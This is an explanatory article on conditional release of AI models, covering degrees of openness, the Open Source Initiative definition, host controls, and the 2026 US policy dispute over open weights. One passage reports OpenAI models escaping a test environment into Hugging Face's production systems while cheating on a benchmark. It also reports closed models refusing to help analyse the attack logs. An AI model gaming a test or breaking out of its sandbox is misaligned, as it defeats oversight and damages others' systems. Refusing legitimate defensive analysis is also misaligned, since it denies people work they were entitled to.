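# Conditional release of AI models: degrees of openness, selective limits, and when keeping a model closed is justified

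## The options between a closed and an open model

Conditional release is any way of making an AI model available that depends on the user, the use, the timing or the model's capabilities. It covers the options between a company keeping a model entirely to itself and publishing everything that went into the model for anyone to use as they like. Most releases fall between these extremes, and developers, researchers and governments disagree about where a capable model should fall.

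"Model" here means a large neural network of the kind behind chatbots and image generators. It uses billions of numbers, called weights, to turn an input into an output. During training, a computer gradually adjusts the weights as it processes an enormous collection of text, images or other examples. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model and alter it, so much of the argument over release is about who gets a copy. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download.

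Open-weight models are now close behind the best commercial ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counted the days open-weight models took to match scores that closed models had already reached. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo was 177. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) compared practice in the European Union, the United States, China and the United Kingdom, and found that developers still share no standard for deciding when or how to publish an advanced model.

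### The parts of a model and their uses

Weights can be used only with an architecture, which is the plan of how the network's layers connect, and inference code, the software that feeds in an input and computes the output. The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the definition of open source software, counts all three together as the model. Someone who has them can run the model on their own machine, study its internals, and fine-tune it, which means training it further on a modest set of new examples. Fine-tuning might make a model better at legal drafting or a minority language, but it might also make the model stop refusing dangerous requests. Fine-tuning costs far less than the original training, which costs hundreds of millions of dollars for a leading model, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

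Someone who has the training data can search it for private records or copyrighted books, look for the source of a bias, or train a new model without the offending part. A tester who has only the weights can establish that a model does badly on, say, medical questions about women, but can't look up what the training data included on the subject.

A model's code has several parts. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, in *Unbundling AI Openness*, separate the code that defines the architecture from the code that runs the training. Other scripts clean and filter the data before training. An outsider with the training code can repeat the developer's procedure, check it against the published account and perhaps improve it. The filtering scripts show what data the developer removed.

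Documentation is the easiest part to publish. It includes technical reports, test results and "model cards", which are short statements of what a model is for and where it fails. Nobel and colleagues add the logs that a system produces in use, which are usually left out of discussions of openness. Their example is a self-driving car that hits a pedestrian. Without the logs, investigators may never learn whether a sensor failed, the software misclassified the pedestrian or somebody attacked the system, and published weights would be of little help.

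### Six levels of release

Most later writers start from the six-level scheme in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023), which Irene Solaiman drew up from five years of public releases. She works at Hugging Face, whose website is a main place for sharing models.

Outsiders have no access to a fully closed model and sometimes don't even know it exists, so good examples are scarce. In 2026, Bengio and colleagues still used Flamingo as an example, an image-and-text model that Google's DeepMind described in 2022.

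The next level is gradual or staged release, where the developer releases a model in steps and looks for misuse between them. The standard example is GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI released in four sizes over nine months in 2019. This level differs from the others because it describes a timetable rather than a kind of access, and by the end of the nine months GPT-2 was a downloadable model.

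Hosted access has two levels, both of which keep the weights on the developer's or a partner's computers. In the more limited one, the user works through an app or website, as with the image generator Midjourney v7. In the other, the customer's own software sends requests through an application programming interface (API). API access allows more research and more products, and the host can extend it, for instance by letting customers fine-tune a model without receiving its weights. In *Open Language Models*, a Harvard guest lecture from October, Lambert (2026) names Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT models as the familiar cases.

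At the downloadable level, the developer releases the weights but withholds something else, usually the training data. A recent example is Mistral Large 4, a model with one trillion parameters (roughly, weights). The French company Mistral put it on Hugging Face in October 2026, after three more weeks of training had raised its coding and cyber-defence scores (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*).

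A fully open model has open weights, data and code. One example is Olmo 3, which the American research institute Ai2 published in November 2025.

Solaiman treats gating as a decision separate from these levels. A gated release is available only to people the developer has approved, and both hosted and downloadable models can be gated. Gating works better for hosted models, because nothing technical stops approved users who have downloaded a model from sharing the files with people who weren't approved. Solaiman still thinks gating downloads has some value, because it adds an obstacle to access.

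Bengio and colleagues include a newer table of sharing options, adapted from work by the Stanford researcher Rishi Bommasani. Its seven rows do not correspond neatly to the six levels.

| Solaiman's level | Example from 2018–2022 | Nearest row in Bengio and colleagues, with their example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Gopher (DeepMind) | Fully closed: Flamingo |
| Gradual or staged | GPT-2 (OpenAI) | No row |
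| Hosted, through an app | Midjourney | Hosted access: Midjourney v7 |
| Cloud or API | GPT-3 (OpenAI) | Two rows: API access to the model (Claude 4) and API access to fine-tuning (GPT-5) |
| Downloadable | OPT-175B (Meta) | Open-weight: Llama 4, DeepSeek R1 |
| Fully open | GPT-J (EleutherAI), BLOOM (BigScience) | Two rows: weights, data and code with use restrictions (BLOOM), or with none |

The newer table leaves out time, so it cannot represent a staged release, and it also leaves out gating. But it is more detailed than Solaiman's scheme in other respects. It separates customers who can only query a model from those who can retrain it, and it divides open models by licence.

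That last change affects how BLOOM, a multilingual system that more than a thousand volunteer researchers built in public, is classified. Solaiman counted it as fully open because all its components could be downloaded, and Lambert still does. Bengio and colleagues put it one step short of fully open because its licence restricts use. They agree on the facts about BLOOM but disagree on whether "open" refers to what a person can get or what a person may do with it.

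### Open weights and open source

Most AI models that people can download are not open source, though the term is applied to almost any of them. Bengio and colleagues prefer "open-weight", because the developer typically publishes the weights but not the training code or data. They give the example of Meta's Llama models, which come with the code to run them but not the code used to train them, and whose licence adds restrictions.

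In 2024 the Open Source Initiative published version 1.0 of a definition meant to settle the matter. Open source AI, on this definition, is a system that anyone may use for any purpose without asking, study, modify, and share with or without changes. (The words "for any purpose" rule out licences that pick among users or uses.) Those freedoms mean little if the developer withholds what a person needs in order to exercise them, so the definition also demands the "preferred form" for making modifications. This has three elements:

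- the parameters, including the weights;
- the complete source code for training and running the system, with the code that processed and filtered the data;
- "data information", detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

The third element, data information, caused the trouble because it is different from the data itself. The developer must describe all the training data, including where they came from and how it chose, labelled and filtered them. It must also list the publicly available data and the data that third parties provide or sell, and say where to find both. Where the developer cannot lawfully or ethically share the data, a full description is enough.

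The Open Source Initiative defends this choice with two arguments in *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*, a set of answers to common questions. The first is that training data are not the preferred form for modifying a model, so critics are wrong to treat them as its source code. An engineer who wants to change a trained model does not usually go back to the original data. The second is that developers cannot always share their data. Medical records are private, copyright law often lets a developer train on a text without redistributing it, and communities protect much Indigenous knowledge by their own rules. Requiring developers to publish all their data would limit open source AI to what people can build from fully open data, which the organisation calls a tiny niche. With a good description of the original data, a hospital could assemble a dataset of the same structure from its own patients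 and carry on from there.

Many people in the software world did not accept this. FOSS Force (2025) returned to two of the critics a year later, Amanda Brock and Bruce Perens, who drafted the original definition of open source software, and found that neither had changed their mind. The main complaint was the lack of a requirement for open training data. Some critics also doubted that the term "open source" could apply to AI at all, and worried that stretching it would make it meaningless. The OECD likewise concluded in a primer on AI openness that the term, which comes from software, doesn't capture what is particular to AI.

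The two sides are partly talking about different freedoms. The Open Source Initiative has a strong case on modification, since people fine-tune models every day without having seen the original data. Its case is weaker on study, because the organisation concedes that data matter for studying a system, and outsiders cannot check a description of data they are not allowed to see. It is also unclear what "substantially equivalent" means when the skilled person has to substitute other data for a large part of the original. The definition requires developers only to list training data that are free to copy and reshare, but the organisation's own answers go somewhat further and require them to share those data.

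Even this contested standard excludes most well-known releases. When volunteers tested existing models against it, Ai2's OLMo, EleutherAI's Pythia and a few others passed. Llama 2, Grok, Microsoft's Phi-2 and Mistral's Mixtral failed because of missing components, incompatible terms or both. The volunteers thought BLOOM would probably pass under a different licence. The Open Source Initiative stresses that these were trial results, not certificates. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases in August 2026 and found that none supplied the data recipe the definition asks for. Fully open models exist, including Olmo 3 and a Swiss national model that Mozilla says came out with weights, data and training code, but they are not the models most people mean when they say that open AI has caught up.

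### Why a single line from closed to open is too simple

Dividing ordinary software into open and closed worked well enough because, as Nobel and colleagues explain, source code was what gave control. One could learn most of what mattered by asking whether people had the code, as they did for Linux but not for Windows. An AI system has several such components, and a developer can open or close each one separately. Nobel and colleagues list data, weights, code, documentation and logs, computing infrastructure, and the safety mechanisms around the model.

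NVIDIA publishes much, but not all, of the data behind its Nemotron models, which Lambert cites as an example of models that are more than open-weight but not fully open source. A developer could also publish thorough documentation while withholding both the data and the weights. A regulator that wants to know how the model was made would find such a release fairly open, though it would be nearly closed to a start-up that wants to build a product.

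Each part also carries its own risk. If a company publishes the design of its safety filters, outside researchers can test and improve them, but attackers also learn what they need to disable. Publishing training data can expose the people in the data. Neither problem has much to do with the weights, so "how open should this model be?" often has no good answer until someone specifies which part they mean. Nobel and colleagues partly return to a single scale when they name five typical configurations, from "fully open" to "fully closed". Their list of components is more useful than these configurations.

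A second difficulty is that a released model may be available without being accessible. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) treats a model as available if a person may have it, and as accessible if that person can actually use it. Access depends on resources, technical usability and what the paper calls utility, which includes whether the model handles the user's language.

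The cost of hardware alone can be prohibitive. Solaiman and colleagues estimated the hardware needed to run Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model with 405 billion parameters. At reduced precision, each parameter takes up one byte, so the model needs 405 gigabytes of memory. That requires at least eight NVIDIA H100 processors at about $25,000 each, or $200,000 before servers and electricity. At the original precision, and with the longest inputs the model accepts, it requires twelve processors, or $300,000. Their estimate for DeepSeek v3 was about $256,000. By the same arithmetic, Mistral Large 4, which has a trillion parameters, would need at least thirteen H100s just to load at one byte per parameter.

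Small models need much less hardware. Developers can train one to imitate a large model, and Solaiman and colleagues note that one such version of DeepSeek's R1, with 8 billion parameters, runs on a personal computer. It does not match the original's performance. People can also rent processors by the hour, or pay a company that already runs the open-weight model.

Using an open model also takes skill. In a 2026 survey by Mozilla and the research firm SlashData, 27% of 1,411 developers named infrastructure or computing costs as a challenge with open models, 24% named maintenance, and 23% named the complexity of deploying and hosting them. Only 17% said that the models weren't good enough. Open models also ended up in real products 12 percentage points less often than closed ones. For people with no technical training, a closed model can be more accessible than an open one. ChatGPT, whose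 weights OpenAI keeps private, is far easier to use than a fully open model that comes as a folder of files. Easy interfaces also help people with bad intentions. Solaiman and colleagues cite simple apps, built on image generators, that people have used to make sexual images of others without their consent.

Poor language support is different, because downloadable weights can help fix it. A model that handles a language badly is of little use to speakers of that language, even if it is freely available. But if they can download the weights, they can fine-tune the model themselves, provided they have enough text or speech to train on. Customers of a hosted model can do this only if the host offers fine-tuning.

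### What a host can do after release

For conditional release, the most important distinction is between hosted access and download. A host has control over the model because it runs every request on its own machines.

| Power | While the developer hosts the model | Once others have the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor | It can log requests, link them to accounts and look for signs of misuse | It cannot see what people do on their own machines |
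| Limit | It can cap the number of requests, filter inputs and outputs, and withhold fine-tuning | Users can run the model without caps, switch off the filters and fine-tune away the refusals |
| Update | It can install a fix for every user at once | It can publish a better version, but nobody has to adopt it |
| Revoke | It can close one account or withdraw the model altogether | It cannot recall the copies |

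A developer can change a published model's behaviour by fine-tuning it, just as a stranger can, and then publish the result. Nobel and colleagues put the third row more strongly, but they overstate the technical problem when they write that developers cannot patch a published model and must retrain it from scratch to correct a fault. As Bengio and colleagues describe it, the problem is that the developer can't reach the copies other people already have. Other companies may also have built products on the faulty version, and those products inherit the fault.

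Whoever hosts the model holds the powers in the middle column, and the host need not be the developer. Many people use open-weight models through a hosting company. By Mozilla's count, eight of the ten most used models in August 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many models, had open weights. Their hosts could log and limit customers' use, or cut them off, much as OpenAI or Anthropic can. But a customer turned away by one host can still try another or download the weights.

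Hugging Face and the code-sharing site GitHub can take a model down after it has been published, and Bengio and colleagues regard this as a significant barrier to casual misuse. It does not stop a determined person if anyone has kept a copy. The importance of this loss of control depends on the model's marginal risk, which is the risk it adds beyond that of tools people already have. Losing control of a weak model may do no harm.

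A developer that hosts a model can publish its weights at any time, but cannot take them back once they are published. The weights may also leak before the developer chooses to release them. In 2022, Stability AI first offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, through hosted access and planned to release the weights later. Solaiman records that they leaked after 12 days.

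## Should openness be required, be the default, or depend on conditions?

People who argue about open models usually hold one of three positions. Some think a developer must publish its model, either always or when the public paid for it. Others think openness should be the default, so a developer publishes unless somebody shows a good reason not to. A third group thinks developers must produce evidence that a capable model is safe enough before they release the weights.

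The default position and the earned position both allow exceptions, but they differ on what to do when evidence is missing. Suppose a company has trained a model that is very good at biology, and nobody has yet measured whether it would help a novice make a pathogen. If openness is the default, the company may publish the model because nobody has shown a danger, whereas if openness must be earned, the company has to wait for the tests.

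One person can hold different positions on different models. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants mandatory safety tests for all "sufficiently capable" models, open or closed. In a statement Anthropic published in July 2026, he also welcomed proposals to exempt weaker models entirely. In effect, developers would have to earn openness for models above some level of capability and could choose it freely for models below that level.

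### Duties and defaults that already exist

The clearest duties concern publicly funded work. In 2017, the Free Software Foundation Europe began a campaign called "Public money, public code", which calls for software paid for by taxpayers to be free for all of them to use and change. Switzerland has put a version of this into law. Since January 2024, its federal bodies must publish the source code of software they develop or commission, unless the rights of others or security reasons prevent it. The law was plainly made for ordinary software, and an agency that published all the code around a model but withheld the weights would not clearly be in breach.

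In *Advancing Open Source AI in India*, a brief prepared with the Indian government's IndiaAI Mission, Gupta, Jain and colleagues (2026) recommend a minimum level of openness for publicly funded AI. They say developers should release, for example, source code, weights, evaluation datasets and adequate documentation, but they do not list training data. Gupta, Jain and colleagues would also give open projects priority when the state allocates computing time, and let officials award points for openness when they buy AI. For riskier systems, they suggest licences that limit the purpose of use, so the required openness could still come with conditions.

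Research funders usually make openness the default. The European Union asks the projects it funds to make their data "as open as possible, as closed as necessary". Researchers publish their data unless they have a reason not to, such as privacy, security or a commercial interest, and they must give that reason in their data management plan. The commercial exception is wide. A laboratory that applied the same rule to model weights could withhold them but would have to explain why.

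The Digital Public Goods Alliance, which keeps a public registry of open technology for development, does not oblige anyone to publish, but it awards a label for which openness is necessary and not sufficient. According to a brief for the G20 countries by Open Future, a European think tank, the United Nations definition of a digital public good includes open AI systems that respect privacy and other laws, do no harm and help attain the UN's development goals. The Alliance began accepting AI systems in May 2025. They must be open source, accessible, adaptable and designed to do no harm, according to *AI systems as digital public goods* (Mirón Torres, 2025).

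Like the Open Source Initiative, the Digital Public Goods Alliance had trouble deciding how to treat training data. According to its *Open AI Guide*, it at first accepted only models with fully open data and software and no serious privacy concerns. Its expert group then worked from the Open Source Initiative's draft definition, which does not require the complete training set. The Alliance's secretariat preferred a strict standard. It argued in *The Role of Open Data in AI systems as Digital Public Goods* that a looser rule for AI than for datasets would undermine open data, and it accepted that fewer AI systems might qualify. United Nations University's *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) has since proposed a separate route for data that need stewardship, plus a small set of mandatory indicators of value and risk.

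A label can be strict because nobody has to apply for it. If the law set the same standard, most well-known open releases would be in breach, since Mozilla found no data recipe in any of the sixteen it examined.

### Whether open weights spread power

The most ambitious argument for a duty is about power. It has four premises:

1. Whoever controls the most capable AI will have great influence over the economy, science and politics.
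2. If a few companies keep the weights to themselves, they decide who may use that AI and on what terms.
3. Once the weights are public, no company can cut anyone off.
4. Power in many hands is safer than power in a few, even if some of the many hands are bad.

Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, defended most of the premises of this argument in July 2026, but not its conclusion that developers should have to publish. He called it dangerous to believe that extreme centralisation is the only safe path, 吕 (2026) reported in *硅谷推翻“闭源安全叙事”，2.8万亿参数中国大模型重构AI开放秩序* for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. On this view, people with capable tools of their own keep each other and large institutions in check. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute also thinks that preventing a mass concentration of power is the clearest argument for open models, according to *Media Monitor*'s (2026) summary of an MIT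 Technology Review article.

The best reply is that weights are only one source of power. David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West argued in *Nature* in 2024 that even the most open model leaves computing power, large datasets, paid labour and the standard development tools with a few firms. A start-up that downloads a model for free still rents its processors from one of the large cloud companies. The three also warned that big companies use talk of openness to shape regulation in their favour.

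Lambert (2026) reports in *Open-source AI without Jensen* that companies hosting open-weight models are struggling to get chips because Anthropic and OpenAI buy so much capacity. As a result, the hosts don't compete much on price. Lambert expects closed laboratories, with their economies of scale, to win for as long as the shortage lasts. Talent is concentrated too. Lambert cites Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis, who attributes the lack of an American rival to the best Chinese open models to a shortage of talent rather than money.

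Open weights can also move power from one company to another without spreading it. If models become cheap and interchangeable, more of the profit goes to whoever sells the scarce input they run on, currently chips. An executive at an AI company accused Nvidia's then chief, Jensen Huang, of wanting this outcome, in a *Financial Times* report quoted in Slashdot's *Jensen Huang's Fall Hits 'Open' Models In Boost to Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). The executive has a stake in the matter, but the economic reasoning is standard. *Open Shouldn't Mean Exempt* (Atkinson, 2025), written by a former lawyer at Ai2 who comes from the open camp, similarly concludes that open-source AI has not upset the existing oligopolies.

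None of this affects the third premise. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into Hugging Face's production systems while trying to cheat on a benchmark. Hugging Face asked commercial closed models to analyse the attack logs, but they refused because the material looked dangerous. The company completed the analysis with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu (also known as Z.ai), which it ran on its own hardware, where no one else's rules could block the work.

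Open weights spread control over how people use a model, but they do much less to spread the ability to build the next one. Public computing power would do more to spread that ability, and Open Future proposes an international institution to provide it. Lambert accepts most of this diagnosis but still thinks that losing open models would concentrate power further. That is a good reason not to ban open models, but a weaker reason to force every developer to publish theirs.

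### Inspection, science, independence and cost

Some people argue that model weights should be public so that outsiders can inspect them. They say companies have reasons to miss or hide their own models' faults, and outsiders can find those faults only if they have the weights. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an industry letter, says that closed models can "fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect". Supporters often point to Linux, where a large community finds and repairs faults.

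The weak premise is that inspection requires public weights. A company can let chosen auditors examine a model's internals on its own machines. Those auditors depend on the company's goodwill, which is a problem, but a law could give a regulator the right to choose them. The comparison with Linux is also imperfect. Most Linux users install the fix when someone finds a security hole, but some people with copies of a published model will want to keep a dangerous ability. The need for inspection seems to justify a duty to admit inspectors more than a duty to publish.

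The scientific case for open models is that other researchers must be able to repeat a result before anyone relies on it. A host can alter or withdraw its model at any time, so nobody can be sure of repeating an experiment on it. Research therefore needs models with fixed weights that researchers can keep. Atkinson lists the benefits: stable experiments, reproducible results, cheap customisation, freedom from some kinds of data contamination, and the chance to study a model's inner workings. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House technology adviser, told Axios that losing access to Chinese open models would be a "big problem for doing research" (*OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*, 2026).

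Scientists can be given a model's weights without releasing them to everyone. Atkinson would give open research special legal protection on four conditions. The institution must be a non-profit, its main purpose must be research, its licences must forbid commercial use and require others to share on the same terms, and only verified researchers at non-profits may get access. This would cover a university laboratory but exclude independent researchers and small companies, who do much of the work on open models. Weights can also leak even when downloads are restricted. And with only the weights, a researcher can repeat experiments on a model but cannot repeat the process that produced it.

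National independence has become a more persuasive argument for openness in the past year. A country that relies on a model hosted abroad can lose access if the host or the host's government decides to cut it off, but it can keep a copy it has downloaded. Governments should therefore ensure that their institutions can download good models. Gupta and colleagues call openness a "lever of strategic autonomy" for India, and Tshilidzi Marwala makes the same case for health ministries and universities in United Nations University's *Open-source AI and the Choice Before Us*. Such a loss of access occurred in the summer of 2026, when US export controls took Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models offline for nearly three weeks after a disagreement about a security flaw, as Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) recounts.

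Downloading a model removes one dependence, but users still rely on a foreign developer for the next version and on foreign chips. On 16 November 2026 the US government issued rules requiring overseas data centres that serve companies in China, Russia and some other countries to identify their end users. It also added licensing requirements for chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, according to *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026). Marwala recognises the difficulty and distinguishes countries that merely consume AI from those that can develop it. Open models can also give their makers influence. Zhou Hongyi, founder of the Chinese security company 360, told Yicai that other countries' national models partly depend on China's open models, and that this strengthens China's position.

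The simplest argument for publishing models is that users pay only for the computing power to run them, and lower prices let more people benefit. American companies have turned to Chinese models because they are cheaper and good enough. AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026) reports that the three most used models on OpenRouter in October 2026 were Chinese. The counterargument is that somebody still has to pay for training, and that a very large model is expensive to run whoever owns it. The Digital Public Goods Alliance (2026) favours small, local models for specific tasks, partly to keep costs under control.

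The arguments from independence and cost have another weakness. They support having some good open models, but not requiring every developer to publish. A health ministry needs one model it can download and adapt, and gains little if every other developer has to publish too. Grants, public procurement and publicly funded models can meet that need without a mandate.

### Objections to a duty

The most serious objection to requiring openness is the risk of misuse. Some future model may help people cause mass harm, developers cannot recall published weights, and a duty without exceptions would force them to publish anyway. Amodei gives the example of a capable model that might let people quickly turn a virus into a weapon using easily obtained materials, while vaccines and other defences would take years to produce and distribute.

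Defenders of openness answer that people misuse closed models too, and that critics should measure the marginal risk of open release. In 2024, Open Future wrote that most claims of grave danger from open models had not been validated, with non-consensual sexual images the notable exception. This argument is weaker now, since the UK's AI Security Institute estimated in July 2026 that the leading open-weight models were only four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities. Even in 2024, it was a better argument against banning existing models than for requiring openness, because a requirement would also cover future models, whose risk nobody can have measured.

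Privacy is mainly an argument against requiring developers to publish training data. Atkinson points out that training sets contain personal information, that filters miss some of it, and that it can't be deleted once published. Requiring only a description of the data could avoid much of this, as the Open Source Initiative's definition does where sharing the data would be unlawful. But the weights may still leak personal information, because a model can memorise parts of its training text and repeat them.

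Companies would also invest less in models if they had to publish the weights, because a rival could then sell access to the same model without paying to train it. Some open-weight laboratories already report difficulty raising money. But companies do publish expensive models voluntarily, because they profit from hosting, hardware or reputation. The objection is also weak against a requirement that covers only publicly funded models, because taxpayers have already paid for them.

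The last objection concerns the people whose work or records went into the training data. They may have agreed to one use, or to none, and publishing the model lets anyone use it for any purpose. For Indigenous and other communities, this raises questions of collective authority as well as individual consent. A developer that lacked permission to use the data has a problem even if it keeps the model closed. Anthropic, whose models are closed, settled a copyright lawsuit over pirated books for $1.5 billion. But publishing the weights makes the problem much harder to fix later.

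Requiring openness from all developers is hard to defend against these objections, especially the one about misuse. Requiring it for publicly funded models is easier to defend, but only with exceptions for security and privacy. With those exceptions, the requirement works much like the European research rule, which makes openness the default. Hardly anyone in the public debate of 2026 asked for more than a default.

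### The dispute of 2026

The fight started on 17 July 2026, when the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters that came close to the best American models at a fraction of the price. Within days there was talk in Washington of banning Chinese models. According to ChinaTechNews.com's *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), which relayed reporting by Axios, the Commerce Department had considered putting Chinese laboratories on its Entity List the year before. Americans would then have needed a government licence to use their technology. Officials were also discussing limiting government purchases and issuing security warnings to discourage companies from using Chinese models.

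Part of the complaint was about distillation, or training one model on the outputs of another. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said officials had found watermarks from American models in Chinese ones, and that the companies responsible could face sanctions. Meanwhile, OpenAI and Anthropic were warning policymakers about the risks of powerful open-weight models. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, replied that stricter scrutiny could become regulatory capture, in which large companies use safety rules to keep out competitors.

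Huang shared the industry letter on 24 July in his first post on X. It had 25 signatories then, and Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* (2026) noted that none of them sold access to a closed frontier model. Google and OpenAI signed over the weekend. The copy Microsoft hosted in August lists more than 200 signatories, but Anthropic did not sign.

The signatories base their case on access, competition and customers' control over their own data and tools. They also argue that openness improves safety, because defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and many outside reviewers will find more faults. They concede that developers lose control of published weights and that altered versions are hard to trace. They ask policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" and to tie protections to "real and demonstrated harms", which makes openness the default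 and puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants a limit.

Amodei answered on 27 July, the day Moonshot made K3's weights available. He wrote that Anthropic had never called for a ban on open-weight models, and that those without dangerous capabilities are "a public good". He argued that barring American businesses from using Chinese models would do little for security, because the people he worries about are unlikely to be running legitimate American businesses. He asked instead for tighter controls on chips going to China, action against large-scale distillation, and the mandatory tests. He agreed with the letter about access, competition and control, but rejected its claim that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thought the opposite was at least as likely.

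Much of the quarrel came from mixing up separate questions. Huang and Amodei both opposed banning American companies from using Chinese models, and neither wanted the government to prohibit open weights as a category. They differed over whether a developer must show that a very capable model is safe before publishing it. The letter's phrase about demonstrated harms is hard to apply here because it could mean harms shown by a test before release or harms that victims have suffered afterwards. The signatories are close to Amodei if they mean the first, but if they mean the second, their rule would come too late, since nobody can undo the release.

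Amodei's proposal leaves open how capable a model must be before it needs testing and what result should stop a release. He accepts that the tests would have to be global to work, with China taking part. Until that happens, an American rule would hold back American developers while Chinese model weights remained available to download.

Neither side offered much evidence on whether attackers or defenders gain more. The Hugging Face break-in supported both sides' arguments. A closed developer's models caused it and an open model helped clear it up, which Nvidia and others took as proof that defenders need open weights. But it also showed how much damage capable models can do when safeguards fail. Letting verified defenders use closed models without the usual blocks might be a narrower remedy for those models' refusals. In September, Anthropic published a report arguing that GLM-5.3, a newer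 Chinese open-weight model, posed a major risk of cyberattacks.

Every party had money at stake. Axios observed in *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) that a company's business model helps predict its position.

| Party | What it wanted | Commercial interest |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | No blanket restrictions; both open and closed frontier models | More models mean more demand for chips, and a wider market makes Nvidia less dependent on a few large customers who might design their own |
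| Microsoft, Dell and other cloud, hardware and software firms | No premature restrictions | They sell the machines and services that run open models, or build products on them |
| Meta, Mistral and Reflection | The same | They already publish weights |
| OpenAI and Google | Signed the letter after first staying out | They earn mainly from closed models, but also publish some open ones |
| Anthropic | No ban; safety tests, chip controls and limits on distillation | It sells access to closed models, and cheap open rivals threaten its prices as it prepares to list its shares |
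| Moonshot, Alibaba and other Chinese developers | Freedom to publish and find users abroad | Cheap open models win customers from American companies |

These interests are a reason to check the arguments, but they don't make the arguments wrong. Amodei argued against a ban even though he admitted it would protect American laboratories from competition. That is some evidence that he isn't arguing only from self-interest, although the measures he does support would also hurt Anthropic's cheaper rivals. Huang's lobbying served Nvidia's interests, but people do need models they can run themselves.

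In September, Simon Hedlin (2026) argued in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that the United States should develop safer open models and share the methods, much as it shared nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union. He fully accepts the worries that users can often remove a model's safeguards easily and that there is no "kill switch". But he argues that most capable open-weight models are Chinese and will spread regardless, so if the United States withdraws, the world will run on models whose safety Americans cannot influence. He thinks the country is equipped to develop safer ones because it has the researchers and an estimated 75% of the world's computing capacity. He also argues that China would have little reason to trust an American proposal for open-weight safety rules if no American model were capable enough to fall under them.

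Hedlin proposes that the government promise tens of billions of dollars to developers whose open models meet set standards of performance and safety, and pay only on delivery. Hedlin also proposes that agencies that benefit from running their own models prefer secure American open models. Closed laboratories could sell open-weight developers the right to train on their outputs. Most of the money would go to American open-weight developers, and some would go to their closed competitors as licence fees. The proposal would subsidise openness only when a model meets the standards, and developers who didn't want the money would not be bound by them.

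The plan depends on safeguards that people can't remove, and those don't exist yet. In October, MIT Technology Review reported on a study that found no current method withstands every attempt at tampering. A safer American model also wouldn't take the less safe Chinese one out of circulation. Users would have to prefer the American model, and they choose largely on price and ability. Lambert thinks the best recent Western open-weight model, Inkling 2 Small from Thinking Machines, is still far behind Kimi K3.1 Pro.

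By late November, Huang, the most powerful backer of the American open-weight camp, had resigned from Nvidia after scrutiny of his ties to a Chinese executive whose former company is suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Lambert expects much of Nvidia's funding for open models to end. The administration still had not restricted Chinese models, but it was considering the milder step of requiring companies such as Airbnb to state on their websites that they use them. Airbnb uses Alibaba's Qwen for customer service and says it runs its few Chinese models only through American providers.

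## Deciding whether the added risk justifies restriction

Whoever carries the burden of proof, someone has to estimate how much harm an open release would add. Most developers and policy writers use some version of the method in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024). Its 25 authors include university researchers and people from Meta, Hugging Face and the Open Source Initiative, so supporters of open models helped write it. The group adapted the method from computer security, where engineers plan a defence by working out who might attack and how.

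The marginal risk of releasing a model is the difference in risk between the world with the release and the world without it. A chatbot that gives accurate facts about dangerous viruses may add very little risk if the same facts are on Wikipedia.

### The six steps

1. **Name the threat.** The analyst specifies the misuse, how somebody would carry it out, who they are and what resources they have. "Cyberattacks" is too broad, because finding holes in software and writing malware need separate analyses.
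2. **Describe the existing risk.** How much of this harm already happens, or could happen, without open models?
3. **Describe the existing defences.** These include technical measures, such as spam filters, and legal ones, such as criminal penalties.
4. **Look for evidence of added risk.** Given what attackers and defenders can already do, what changes when the weights are public?
5. **Ask how easily people could defend against the new risk.** Defenders will adapt, and open models may help them.
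6. **State the assumptions and uncertainties.** The answer may depend on a forecast about better models, cheaper hardware or quicker attackers.

One of the two cases Kapoor and colleagues examined was sexual images of real people made without their consent. People had long used Photoshop for this, and a bot on the messaging service Telegram had already produced more than 100,000 such images of women. Platforms could take images down, but the software ran on ordinary devices and had spread widely. Open image generators worsened the problem because people could fine-tune them to depict a particular person, then share the result with others who had no technical skill. A company that hosts an image generator can block such requests, but users of an open one can remove the block. New defences seemed hard to build because many of the generators run on a laptop or even a phone, although platforms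 could crack down on versions tailored to this purpose. Kapoor and colleagues concluded that the marginal risk was considerable.

By contrast, Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk to be low in the other case, automated searches for security holes in software. Attackers already had good tools, such as fuzzers, which feed a program many odd inputs until it breaks. Defenders had the same tools and better access to their own systems. In February 2024, the researchers knew of no evidence that attackers had successfully automated the search with open models. A host would also struggle to spot the misuse, because criminals and security engineers make much the same requests.

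That verdict is now out of date, and the sixth step identifies the assumptions to re-examine. The verdict assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that the balance between attack and defence wouldn't change dramatically as models improved. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) cites early polling of experts that suggests AI may favour attackers, at least in the short term. The same framework could therefore lead to a different verdict for a model released today.

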